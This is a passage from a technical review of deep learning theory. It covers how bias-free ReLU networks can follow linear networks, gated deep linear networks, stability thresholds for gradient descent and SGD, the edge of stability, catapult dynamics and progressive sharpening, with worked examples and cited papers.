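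They also used the kernel to predict how well fine-tuning would work. Before training, they computed it on 32 random examples from each of four tasks and took the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue, with a small constant added to both. With the same trainable matrices in each task, the ratios were 2,320, 451, 39 and 9.6, and the accuracies after training were 73.3%, 83.6%, 88.2% and 89.5%. Lower ratios went with higher accuracies across all four tasks, but that is a small sample, and the ratio predicted accuracy much less well within a task. On the grammar task, changing which matrices to train reduced the ratio from 11,618 to 2,320 but left the accuracy at about 73%.

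The evidence is less direct for a larger model. Kowsher and Chen (2026), in *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B, which has about eight billion weights. They report that the mean drift of the weights stayed below 0.011 in every group and take this to justify a tangent-kernel analysis. But the SST-2 results show that small weight movement does not guarantee a small departure from linearity, and Liu and colleagues' calculation shows that small movements of individual weights can add up to a large distance.

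Kowsher and Chen's analysis predicts that, in a model that reads text from left to right, the last positions in a sequence carry the most information for fine-tuning. They therefore computed gradients through only the last 100 to 500 positions, which saved memory and matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning in nearly all their tests. But later positions have access to more of the text whether or not training is linear, so this result does not test the linear approximation. Kowsher and Chen describe the kernel as a guide to design, not an exact account of the dynamics.

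### ReLU networks that follow a linear network

An exact equivalence with a linear network does not need the weights or features to stay still. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2024), in *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Effectively Linear Networks?*, start from the identity

σ(z) = z/2 + |z|/2

for the ReLU. In a two-layer network without bias terms, the first part adds up to a linear function of the input and the second to an even function, one that takes the same value at x and −x. An odd function changes sign when x does, so the only odd functions that such a network can represent are linear. The same holds for the leaky ReLU with a slope β between 0 and 1 for negative inputs.

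Suppose the training set is symmetric, so that for every input x with target y it also contains −x with target −y. A hidden unit is active on exactly one input of each pair, if neither lies on its kink. The product yx is the same for both inputs, so the average that drives the unit's early growth is half the average over the whole data set, whichever way the unit points. This removes the dependence on direction that makes ReLU units turn towards different examples.

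Two inputs, 1 and −1, with targets 1 and −1 show the effect on the training path. Let one hidden unit have incoming and outgoing weights u and the other have incoming and outgoing weights −u. With ReLUs, each unit is active on one example, the output is u²x, and with the loss averaged over the examples, the product s = u² follows

ds/dt = s(1 − s).

Without the ReLUs, the output is 2u²x, and s = 2u² follows ds/dt = 2s(1 − s). The two networks go through the same functions during training, but the ReLU network takes twice as long, and its weights are √2 times as large when both compute the same function.

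Zhang and colleagues prove this for any symmetric data set and any number of hidden units, with the square loss or the logistic loss. With a leaky ReLU of slope β, training is (1 + β)/2 times as fast as in the linear network. The theorem requires each unit's incoming weights to equal one shared vector multiplied by the unit's output weight. The squares of the positive output weights must also have the same sum as the squares of the negative ones, so that the even parts of the units cancel. When training starts from small random weights, the first condition becomes approximately true during the initial plateau. The second is approximately true when the network is wide. In simulations from small random weights, the rescaled weights of the ReLU and linear networks differed by less than 0.3%.

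Results for linear networks then apply directly. With the square loss, the ReLU network converges to the least-squares linear fit, and with the logistic loss on separable data it converges to the maximum-margin direction.

The maximum-margin theorem of Lyu and colleagues for leaky ReLU networks does not assume exact alignment. For a network with m units, it holds with probability 1 − 2^(−(m−1)) over the starting weights, which is 50% for two units and 99.8% for ten. In the remaining cases, all the units grow with output weights of the same sign, so they act as a single leaky ReLU unit, which cannot represent a linear function.

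Lyu and colleagues' proof linearises the flow near zero weights and shows that the network afterwards behaves like one with two units, one for each sign. This approximation holds up to any fixed time if the starting weights are small enough, but the theorem concerns infinite time from a fixed start. The order of the two limits therefore matters, as it does in the weight-decay argument in the Theory III papers. Lyu and colleagues handle the infinite-time limit with a separate theorem. It shows that once the weights are large and their direction is close enough to one that locally maximises the margin, their direction converges to a nearby one with the same margin.

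Lyu and colleagues suggest making a data set symmetric by adding the mirror image of every example, but this can prevent learning. For example, a two-layer ReLU network without biases can classify three inputs on a circle at 0, 60 and 120 degrees with labels +1, −1 and +1. Adding their mirror images gives six points with alternating labels around the circle, which the network cannot classify. The even part of its output helps one point of each mirrored pair exactly as much as it hurts the other, so the linear part would have to classify all six correctly, which no linear function can do.

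The equivalence also fails in deeper networks, because bias-free ReLU networks with three layers can represent nonlinear odd functions. Zhang and colleagues find that deeper networks still develop weights with a simple block structure if the target is linear. They prove that a network with exactly this structure keeps it and follows the equations of a deep linear network with changed constants. They conjecture from experiments that training from small weights leads to this structure.

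### Several linear networks in one

Without symmetry, a ReLU network can still behave like several linear networks trained on different examples. Zhang and colleagues show that if all the inputs are mutually perpendicular and the initial weights are small, a two-layer ReLU network behaves like two linear networks, one trained on the examples with positive labels and the other on those with negative labels. This explains the staged learning in the earlier problem with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) and targets 2 and −4, where each drop in the loss came from one of these linear networks.

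Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, turned this idea into a class of models called gated deep linear networks. Each layer, or each connection between layers, has a gate that multiplies its signal by a number such as 0 or 1. The gates depend on the example but not on the weights, and the researcher specifies them in advance as part of the data. The network can therefore compute nonlinear functions of the input, while its output depends on the weights in the same way as in a deep linear network.

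The data affect the training equations only through gate-weighted averages over the examples. These averages form an input-target correlation matrix for each path from input to output, and an input-input correlation matrix for each pair of paths. If these matrices have compatible singular vectors and the starting weights match those vectors, the equations split into separate modes, as they do for an ordinary linear network.

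The standard test is XOR, with inputs (±1, ±1) and a label that is +1 if the two entries agree and −1 if they differ. No linear network can learn it, but a gated network with four paths, each open for one example, can. Its predicted loss curve closely matched simulations of a ReLU network with 128 hidden units. A ReLU unit that points along (1, 1) is active only on that input, and the inputs (1, −1) and (−1, 1) lie on its kink. If the unit has a positive output weight and turns far enough to become active on either of these, that example's negative label pushes it back. The unit therefore slides along the kink at the speed the gated network predicts.

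Gates also show how architecture affects learning. In one task, a network had seven input domains and seven output domains, connected through a shared layer. Each input domain was trained with only four of the output domains. The shared weights lie on more paths than the others, so they learn faster, and the network mapped all the input domains to the same internal representation. It then gave correct outputs for combinations of domains it had never trained on.

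Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Make Haste Slowly*, ask which gated network corresponds to a given ReLU network. One always exists, because the gates can copy the ReLU units' on/off pattern throughout training. But copying the pattern requires training the ReLU network first, so it can't predict how that training will go. The comparison is useful if a few gating patterns that stay fixed during training are enough to match the ReLU network.

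The first example adds a third entry to the XOR inputs, equal to Δ for positive examples and −Δ for negative ones, which makes the classes linearly separable for any Δ > 0. One candidate network has two paths, one open for the positive examples and the other for the negative ones, and it learns a linear boundary. The other has four paths, one per example. From small weights, a path grows at a rate equal to the length of the average of yx over the data set, where examples that do not use the path count as zero. The rate is Δ/2 for the two-path network, since the first two entries cancel, and √(2 + Δ²)/4 for the four-path network. The rates are equal at Δ = √(2/3) ≈ 0.82.

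Simulated ReLU networks with 128 hidden units followed whichever gated network was faster. Below Δ ≈ 0.82, they therefore learned a nonlinear boundary, even though a linear one would have classified every example correctly.

In Jarvis and colleagues' second task, the network must output an object's properties in one of three contexts. Some properties are the same in every context, while others apply in only one. The gated network that matches the ReLU network has context-specific paths that are each open in two of the three contexts, whereas a modular solution would use a separate group of units for each context. They prove that no other gating pattern matches. Sharing units across contexts reduces the loss fastest, but each path then makes errors that the others must correct.

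These solutions rely on the same assumptions about singular vectors as before. If the correlation matrices do not share singular vectors, a reduced set of equations still exists, but the modes interact and there is rarely a closed-form solution.

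## What changes when the steps are finite?

Most of the analysis so far replaced gradient descent with gradient flow, but gradient descent takes finite steps, so it can overshoot. Near a minimum with Hessian H, as near a saddle, each step of size η multiplies a small displacement by I − ηH, which is 1 − ηλ along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ. When λ is positive, gradient flow always pulls the weights back, but gradient descent does so only if λ < 2/η, which keeps the multiplier between −1 and 1. If λ is above 1/η, the weights jump from one side of the minimum to the other, and if it is above 2/η, the jumps grow. A minimum is therefore linearly stable if its sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of H, is below 2/η. Neutral directions, where λ = 0, have multiplier 1 at every step size.

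### Which minima can gradient descent reach?

In the two-weight network with target 1, the sharpness at a minimum is a² + b². With η = 0.9, the stability threshold 2/η is 2.22. The minimum (1, 1) has sharpness 2 and multiplier −0.8, so it is stable. The minimum (√2, 1/√2) fits the example equally well, but it has sharpness 2.5 and multiplier −1.25, so it is unstable. Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, shows that for η < 1 the stable minima are those with |a² − b²| < (2/η)√(1 − η²). At η = 0.9 this bound is 0.97. For η > 1 no minimum is stable.

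Weights that start near an unstable minimum can still end at a stable one. If e is the error ab − 1, a step changes a² − b² to (1 − η²e²)(a² − b²), so oscillation alone reduces the imbalance. The same formula described label noise earlier. If the weights start at (1.417, 0.713), where the output is 1.01, gradient flow stops almost at once near (√2, 1/√2). Under gradient descent with η = 0.9, the error changes sign at every step and grows to 0.32 after 19 steps. By then a² − b² has dropped from 1.5 to about 1.1, and it keeps dropping until the oscillation dies out. The weights settle near (1.19, 0.84), where the sharpness is 2.13.

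Hofmann derives a formula for the end point of such a burst by averaging over the oscillation. With ε = ηλ − 2 and μ = 2(1 − η²)/η², the quantity (μ + 4ε)/(μ + 2ε)² is the same before and after the burst. ε starts at 0.25 and ends at −0.08, which again gives a sharpness of 2.13. This is below the stability threshold but above the sharpness of the flattest minimum. *Convergence Rates for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2025) proves a similar result for overparametrised least-squares problems. In one range of step sizes, sharpness falls during the oscillation until the nearby minimum is stable, and the weights then converge exponentially to a minimum that is not the flattest.

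Chemnitz and colleagues show that, apart from borderline cases, the linearised map determines whether an isolated minimum is stable when its Hessian has only positive eigenvalues. As with strict saddles, training from random starting weights generically has probability zero of converging to an unstable minimum of this kind.

The criterion can also exclude some kinds of nonlinear solution. Hofmann considers the output b·tanh(a) with target 1. When a is large, the tanh is saturated and a perfect fit has a sharpness close to 1. The flattest fit has tanh²(a) = 1/√2 and a sharpness of 0.83. For step sizes between 2 and 2.41, the saturated fits are unstable, but fits near the flattest one remain stable.

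### What stable minima look like as functions

At a perfect fit the Hessian is Σₙ gₙgₙᵀ, so the sharpness is at least |gₙ|² for every example. This limits how sharply the learned function can bend. Take a two-layer ReLU network with one input x, whose unit i contributes aᵢ·max(wᵢx + bᵢ, 0). The unit has a kink at some input tᵢ, where the slope of the function changes by |aᵢwᵢ|. If the unit is active on example n, it contributes

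wᵢ²(xₙ − tᵢ)² + aᵢ²(1 + xₙ²) ≥ 2√(1 + xₙ²) · |aᵢwᵢ| · |xₙ − tᵢ|

to |gₙ|². At a stable minimum, the sum of |aᵢwᵢ|·|xₙ − tᵢ| over the units active on xₙ is therefore less than 1/(η√(1 + xₙ²)). Large steps rule out big changes of slope far from the edge of the data. For example, suppose two units that switch on to the right make the output rise from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 0.1, and the last example is at x = 1. The sharpness is then at least 53.7, so the fit is unstable for η above 0.037.

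Chao Ma and Lexing Ying used a related argument for deeper networks in 2021. If δ is the derivative of the output with respect to the first layer's result W₁x, the gradient with respect to W₁ is δxᵀ and the gradient with respect to the input is W₁ᵀδ. The input gradient is therefore at most |W₁|/|x| times as long as the weight gradient. If |W₁| is not large, a limit on the sharpness also limits how steeply the output varies with the input near the training examples.

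This protection weakens with more input dimensions. On a line, a ReLU unit can be active on a single example only if that example is leftmost or rightmost, but on a sphere it can be active on any one example alone. If N examples with random labels ±1 lie at distance 1 from the origin, and the network has one such unit for each, the gradients gₙ are perpendicular, and a suitable scaling of the weights gives each a squared length of 2√2. The sharpness is 2.83 for any N, so this memorised solution is stable for every η below 0.71.

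Tongtong Liang and colleagues proved in 2025 that the guarantee flatness gives on prediction error gets exponentially worse as the input dimension grows. Their worst cases use units that are rarely active but have large weights, a pattern they call neural shattering. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues saw similar units appear in a small controlled experiment in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026).

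Large steps can also help a network learn. Ahn, Bubeck and colleagues (2022), in *Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"*, study losses ℓ(xy) with minima along the y axis. Gradient flow conserves y² − x², so the starting weights determine the sharpness of the minimum it reaches. If that sharpness is above 2/η, where η is the step size, gradient descent leaves the flow's path and jumps back and forth across the axis. In their simplified two-layer networks, a unit learns a threshold below which it stays off only if the step size exceeds the critical value at which these jumps begin.

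### Training on random subsets

Stochastic gradient descent has a stricter threshold if we measure stability by the average squared displacement. Consider one direction at a perfect fit, where the curvature of the individual examples has mean h and variance s². If a step uses B examples drawn independently, it multiplies the mean squared displacement by

(1 − ηh)² + η²s²/B.

This factor is below 1 exactly when h + s²/(Bh) < 2/η. So the minimum must be flat, and the curvature must vary little from one example to another. Lei Wu, Chao Ma and Weinan E introduced conditions of this kind in 2018.

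The same factor results from taking a full gradient step with probability 1 − 1/B and a step on one example with probability 1/B. *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD* (2023) proves a version of this equivalence in any number of dimensions, where the probability of a step on one example is roughly 1/B. Smaller batches can only lower the threshold, but with moderate batch sizes it is close to that of full gradient descent.

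The mean squared displacement can mislead because rare large displacements dominate it. Suppose half the examples have curvature ½ and half have curvature 3/2. Full gradient descent is stable for η < 2. With one example per step, the mean squared displacement shrinks only for η < 1.6. In a typical run, however, the displacement shrinks as long as |1 − η/2|·|1 − 3η/2| < 1, which holds up to η ≈ 2.67. The average of the logarithms of these two factors is a Lyapunov exponent, and *Characterizing Dynamical Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Overparameterized Learning* (2024) proves that its sign determines whether SGD can accumulate at a given perfect fit.

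All these criteria linearise the update. Mulayoff and Stich (2026), in *On the Stability of Nonlinear Dynamics in GD and SGD*, find that a single unstable batch can make the nonlinear dynamics diverge in expectation, even when averaging over batches makes the linear dynamics stable. In the example, the linear mean-square criterion allows η = 1.5, but a step on a data point with curvature 3/2 multiplies the displacement by −1.25. Mulayoff and Stich also prove that the nonlinear dynamics stay stable in expectation if every batch is linearly stable, which here requires η < 4/3.

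### Training at the edge of stability

Linear analysis predicts that training breaks down if the sharpness exceeds 2/η. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues reported that full-batch gradient descent instead drives the sharpness up to 2/η and keeps it there, across architectures, data sets and loss functions. The loss jumps up and down from step to step but falls over longer periods. They called this regime the edge of stability.

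*The Origin of Edge of Stability* (Litman, 2026) shows a typical run of a three-layer GELU network trained on CIFAR-10 with the square loss and η = 0.5. The sharpness rises to about 2/η = 4 and stays near that value.

Kwag and colleagues tested whether the step size sets this level. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 512 units on 10,000 photographs of cars and trucks, using the square loss and η = 0.01, for 10,000 steps. When the sharpness reached 200, they split the run and halved the step size in one branch. The sharpness in that branch began rising again towards the new threshold of 400, while in the other it stayed near 200. Because the two branches shared all their earlier training, the difference is good evidence that the step size stops the rise.

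The branch at the edge also learned mislabelled images and images far from their class average faster, while the branch with the halved step size learned typical and borderline images faster. The effect appeared with other architectures and optimisers, but it weakened on a data set with more classes.

The edge is less visible in some settings. Cohen and colleagues noted that shallow networks and easy data sets produce little or no sharpening.

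### When is an oscillation stable?

Whether gradient descent stays bounded at the threshold depends on terms that linearisation drops. Take a loss L(x) with a minimum at x = 0, and write λ, p and q for its second, third and fourth derivatives there. With η = 2/λ, a step is

x ← −x − (p/λ)x² − (q/3λ)x³,

up to terms of higher order. Applying the step twice cancels the quadratic terms and leaves

x ← x − 2(p²/λ² − q/(3λ))x³.

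The displacement shrinks if the bracket is positive, which means

3(L''')² > L''L''''.

If the inequality is reversed, the displacement grows. For x²/2 + x⁴, for example, p = 0 and q = 24, so gradient descent with η = 2 diverges from any nonzero start. A negative q helps prevent this growth because the loss rises more slowly than a parabola, so the curvature falls as the weights move away from the minimum. A nonzero p of either sign also helps because it shifts the centre of the oscillation towards the flatter side.

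When the step size η is slightly larger than 2/λ, the minimum is unstable, but x settles into alternating between two points, each about √((ηλ − 2)/(p²/λ² − q/(3λ))) from the minimum. Mathematicians call this change a flip bifurcation, or period doubling. Chen and Bruna studied the condition on the derivatives for this to happen in *Beyond the Edge of Stability via Two-step Gradient Updates*.

*Rod Flow* (2026) gives a simple example, the loss Sw²/2 − Qw⁴/4, on which gradient descent with step size η can oscillate with squared amplitude (S − 2/η)/Q. With S = 11, Q = 1 and η = 0.2, the weight jumps between 1 and −1. The curvature at 0 is 11, above the stability threshold of 2/η = 10, but the average curvature between the two points is exactly 10. *Beyond the Quadratic Approximation* (2022) argues more generally that gradient descent with too large a step does not diverge if the loss grows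 more slowly than a parabola around the minimum, though in several dimensions the motion can become chaotic.

In the two-weight network with a = b = s, the update is s ← s − ηs(s² − 1). This is gradient descent on the loss (s² − 1)²/4, whose second, third and fourth derivatives at s = 1 are 2, 6 and 6, so the condition holds (108 > 12). Hofmann solves the oscillation exactly. At η = 1.1, s alternates between 1.116 and 0.815, where the curvature of the loss is 2.74 and 0.99, respectively. The first is above the threshold of 1.82 and the second is below it.

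This cycle is stable up to η = √5 − 1 ≈ 1.24. As η increases further, cycles of length 4, 8 and so on appear at ever closer intervals, and chaotic motion begins at about 1.30. The weights remain bounded up to η = 2. If the hidden unit is a ReLU, however, a step can carry s below zero when η is above about 1.6 and permanently switch the unit off.

### Oscillating next to a surface of minima

Mulayoff and Stich extend the condition to many weights. Gan (2026), in *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, writes it as a positive value of the first Lyapunov coefficient

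c₁ = (η/2)·∇³L[v, v, h] − (η/6)·∇⁴L[v, v, v, v],

where v is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue and h = H⁻¹∇³L[v, v]. With one weight this reduces to the inequality above.

The perfect fits of an overparametrised network are not isolated, so H has no inverse. Gan uses the pseudoinverse instead and separates motion perpendicular to the surface of minima from motion along it. In the perpendicular direction, a positive c₁ keeps the oscillation bounded. Along the surface, the oscillation pushes the weights towards lower sharpness. For the two-weight network, c₁ is 16η/(a² + b²)², which is positive at every minimum.

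Gan's theorem covers the case where the step size is exactly 2/λ for some minimum on the surface, where linear analysis is inconclusive. If c₁ is positive and the sharpness changes to first order along the surface, gradient descent converges to a perfect fit from any starting point close enough to that minimum. With η = 0.8, for example, the minimum (√2, 1/√2) lies exactly on the threshold and satisfies both conditions. The theorem also requires a single largest eigenvalue and positive curvature in every direction that leaves the surface. It does not show that training gets near such a minimum. Gan cites preliminary evidence that trained fully connected networks have a positive c₁, but there is no theory of why.

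In an earlier paper, *Product-Stability* (2026), Gan proved convergence from points with sharpness above 2/η for losses f(ab) that satisfy 3(f''')² > f''f'''' at the minimum of f. Binary cross-entropy with a target probability r strictly between 0 and 1 meets this condition. With m = r(1 − r), the difference between the two sides is m²(2 − 6m), which is positive because m is at most ¼. The square loss gives zero on both sides, so it does not meet the condition, and the two-weight network is stable with that loss only because the product ab is curved.

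### How oscillation lowers the sharpness

Alex Damian, Eshaan Nichani and Jason Lee explained why the sharpness stays near 2/η instead of continuing to rise. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, restate the argument. Let x be the displacement along the top eigenvector v, and let y be the amount by which the sharpness S exceeds 2/η. The gradient of S with respect to the weights equals ∇³L[v, v], so a displacement x adds ½x²∇S to the gradient of the loss. This term has the same sign on both sides of the oscillation, so at every step it pushes the weights towards lower sharpness. The approximate equations are

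x ← −(1 + ηy)x, y ← y + η(α − βx²/2).

α is the rate at which the ordinary gradient raises the sharpness, and β is the squared length of the part of ∇S perpendicular to v. When y is positive, x grows exponentially. Once x² exceeds 2α/β, the sharpness starts to fall. When it drops below 2/η, x shrinks, and the sharpness eventually rises again. Small oscillations around the balance point x² = 2α/β, y = 0 have a period of about 4.4/(η√α) steps.

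On the valley floor of the two-weight network, α is zero and β is 4(a² − b²)²/(a² + b²). Nothing pushes the sharpness back up, so the earlier run had a single burst and then converged.

Damian and colleagues prove that gradient descent stays close to a simpler path plus this oscillation for on the order of 1/(η√α) steps. The simpler path follows the gradient but projects out any movement that would raise the sharpness above 2/η. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) derives a continuous version, called the central flow, in a two-weight example with a valley whose sharpness equals the position y along it. A weak extra term in the loss pulls the weights towards larger y. With η = 0.3, the weights move up the valley, fluctuate and stop at y = 2/η ≈ 6.7. As the extra term gets weaker, the path converges to gradient flow confined to the stable part of the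 valley.

The theorem of Damian and colleagues assumes that only one eigenvalue is near the threshold 2/η. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, measured a small transformer at the edge of stability and found several eigenvalues 5% to 14% above 2/η, so the assumption fails there. The curvature along the step, however, equalled 2/η. An exact identity in Litman's paper shows why this curvature is the relevant quantity. Consecutive steps satisfy dₖ₊₁ = (I − ηH̄)dₖ, where H̄ is the Hessian averaged along step k. The next step therefore reverses step k exactly when H̄dₖ = (2/η)dₖ, whatever the other eigenvalues are.

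### Why small batches settle lower

With mini-batches the sharpness levels off below 2/η, and it settles lower for smaller batches. Liao and colleagues explain this by adding noise of variance σ² along the top eigenvector. The noise adds η²σ² to the mean of x² at every step, so x² can stay constant only if 1 + ηy is slightly below 1. The equation for y still fixes the mean of x² at 2α/β, and together the two conditions give a sharpness of about

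2/η − ηβσ²/(4α).

Smaller batches give a larger σ², so the plateau is lower. The short derivation treats x and y as independent, but the formula agreed well with measurements on fully connected, convolutional and residual networks trained on CIFAR-10. Under mini-batches, the quantity that settles at 2/η is the average curvature of each batch's own loss along that batch's gradient. Andreyev and Beneventano identified this quantity in 2025 and called it batch sharpness.

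### The catapult effect

A step size can also be too large for the starting weights. For a model that is linear in its weights, the loss then grows without limit, but a nonlinear network can recover. Take the two-weight network with target 0, so that the output f = ab is also the error, and let k = a² + b² be its tangent kernel. Gradient descent gives

f ← f(1 − ηk + η²f²), k ← k − ηf²(4 − ηk).

When training starts at a = 10, b = 0.1 with η = 0.03, ηk is about 3. At first the output changes sign and nearly doubles at every step. The loss climbs from 0.5 to about 400 in six steps, but the growing output reduces k through the second equation. Once ηk is small enough, the loss falls to zero, and k ends near 7.5, down from 100. If ηk had started above 4, k would have increased and the weights would have diverged. Aitor Lewkowycz and colleagues discovered this behaviour in 2020 and named it the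 catapult phase.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022) prove in *Quadratic Models for Understanding Catapult Dynamics of Neural Networks* that expanding a network to second order in its weights is enough to produce the catapult effect. They expand a wide two-layer ReLU network with m units and train it on one example. The loss falls steadily when the learning rate η is below 2/λ₀, where λ₀ is the tangent kernel at the start of training. When η is between 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀, the loss first rises to at least the order of m(ηλ₀ − 2)²/log m, then returns to an ordinary size. They also analyse training on several examples with one-dimensional inputs.

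The range of catapult step sizes does not shrink as the width grows. The first-order expansion becomes more accurate within any fixed distance of the start, but the weights move further in wider networks, so the lazy approximation of wide networks holds only for step sizes below 2/λ₀. In experiments on image, speech and text data, both networks and their quadratic expansions predicted new examples better after a catapult.

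### Deep linear networks beyond the threshold

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (Ghosh, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) studies linear networks with L layers that learn a target matrix. If the target's largest singular value is σ, the balanced minimum, where all layers contribute equally, has sharpness Lσ^(2 − 2/L). For σ = 4, the sharpness is 8 with two layers and about 19 with three, so the largest stable step size drops from 0.25 to 0.105. This may be one reason shallow networks show the edge of stability less often.

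If η exceeds the threshold by a factor of up to √2 and the starting weights are small enough, the imbalance between layers shrinks at every step. The weights then oscillate around the balanced minimum, which is the flattest one. Only the few modes with sharpness above 2/η oscillate, while the others converge. Larger steps lead through period doubling to chaos, as in the two-weight network.

These results assume that the singular vectors of the layers stay aligned with the target. Hofmann tests this assumption for two layers and two modes with singular values s₁ > s₂, where the first mode oscillates in a two-step cycle and the second has converged. The alignment is stable exactly when η(s₁ + s₂) < 2. With η = 0.28 and singular values 4 and 1, η(s₁ + s₂) is 1.4 and the alignment holds. With singular values 4 and 3.4 it is 2.07, and in simulations such networks end up misaligned and keep oscillating.

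Training with large steps does not always lead to flat, balanced solutions either. In *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, Liang and Montufar (2026) find that the outcome of matrix factorisation can be chaotic near the critical step size, with no simple bias towards balance, small norm or flatness. Adding regularisation makes the boundary between starting points that converge and those that diverge a fractal.

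### What makes the sharpness rise?

The account of self-stabilisation takes α > 0 as given, meaning that ordinary gradient steps increase the sharpness. Litman argues that the trajectory must approach 2/η from any start. The argument uses an exact identity for the total change in loss,

Σₖ |dₖ|²(2/η − rₖ) = 2(L(w₀) − L(w_K)),

where rₖ is a weighted average of the curvature along step k. The right side is bounded, so if the sum of the squared step lengths grows without limit, the maximum of rₖ must get arbitrarily close to 2/η or exceed it. But if training converges quickly the sum stays finite. With very small steps it is about η times the total drop in loss, and the bound then says only that the curvature is at least about zero somewhere. The identity limits what can happen in a long run of large steps, but it does not explain why the sharpness rises in the first place.

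In linear networks that start from small weights, the sharpness rises because the weights grow. In the two-weight network, it rises from about 1 near the origin to 2 at the balanced minimum. Hofmann notes that this is growth in the signal and differs from the slow, data-driven sharpening of real networks.

*A Minimalist Example of Edge-of-Stability and Progressive Sharpening* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates progressive sharpening in a two-layer network with two inputs, only one of which affects the target. A calculation for a network of this type shows how an irrelevant input can cause the sharpening. Let the output be a(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂) and the target x₁. The inputs are uncorrelated, with variances 1 and 100. When b₂ is small, the curvature in the direction of b₂ is 100a². If a and b₁ both start at 0.1, gradient flow raises a to about 1 as it fits the target, and this curvature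 grows from 1 to 100.

With η = 0.05 the threshold is 40, so every perfect fit with a² > 0.4 is unstable. Oscillations of b₂ add 100ab₂² to the gradient for a. This shrinks a, and b₁ can grow to compensate, so the network can still fit the target exactly at a stable point such as a = 0.6, b₁ ≈ 1.67.

*Second-order regression models exhibit progressive sharpening to the edge of stability* (2022) finds that sharpening also occurs outside neural networks, in regression models that are quadratic in their weights. It suggests that sharpening may be a general property of learning in high-dimensional nonlinear models. For practical networks, the evidence that α is positive during most of training comes from experiments, and Gan describes the cause as unresolved.
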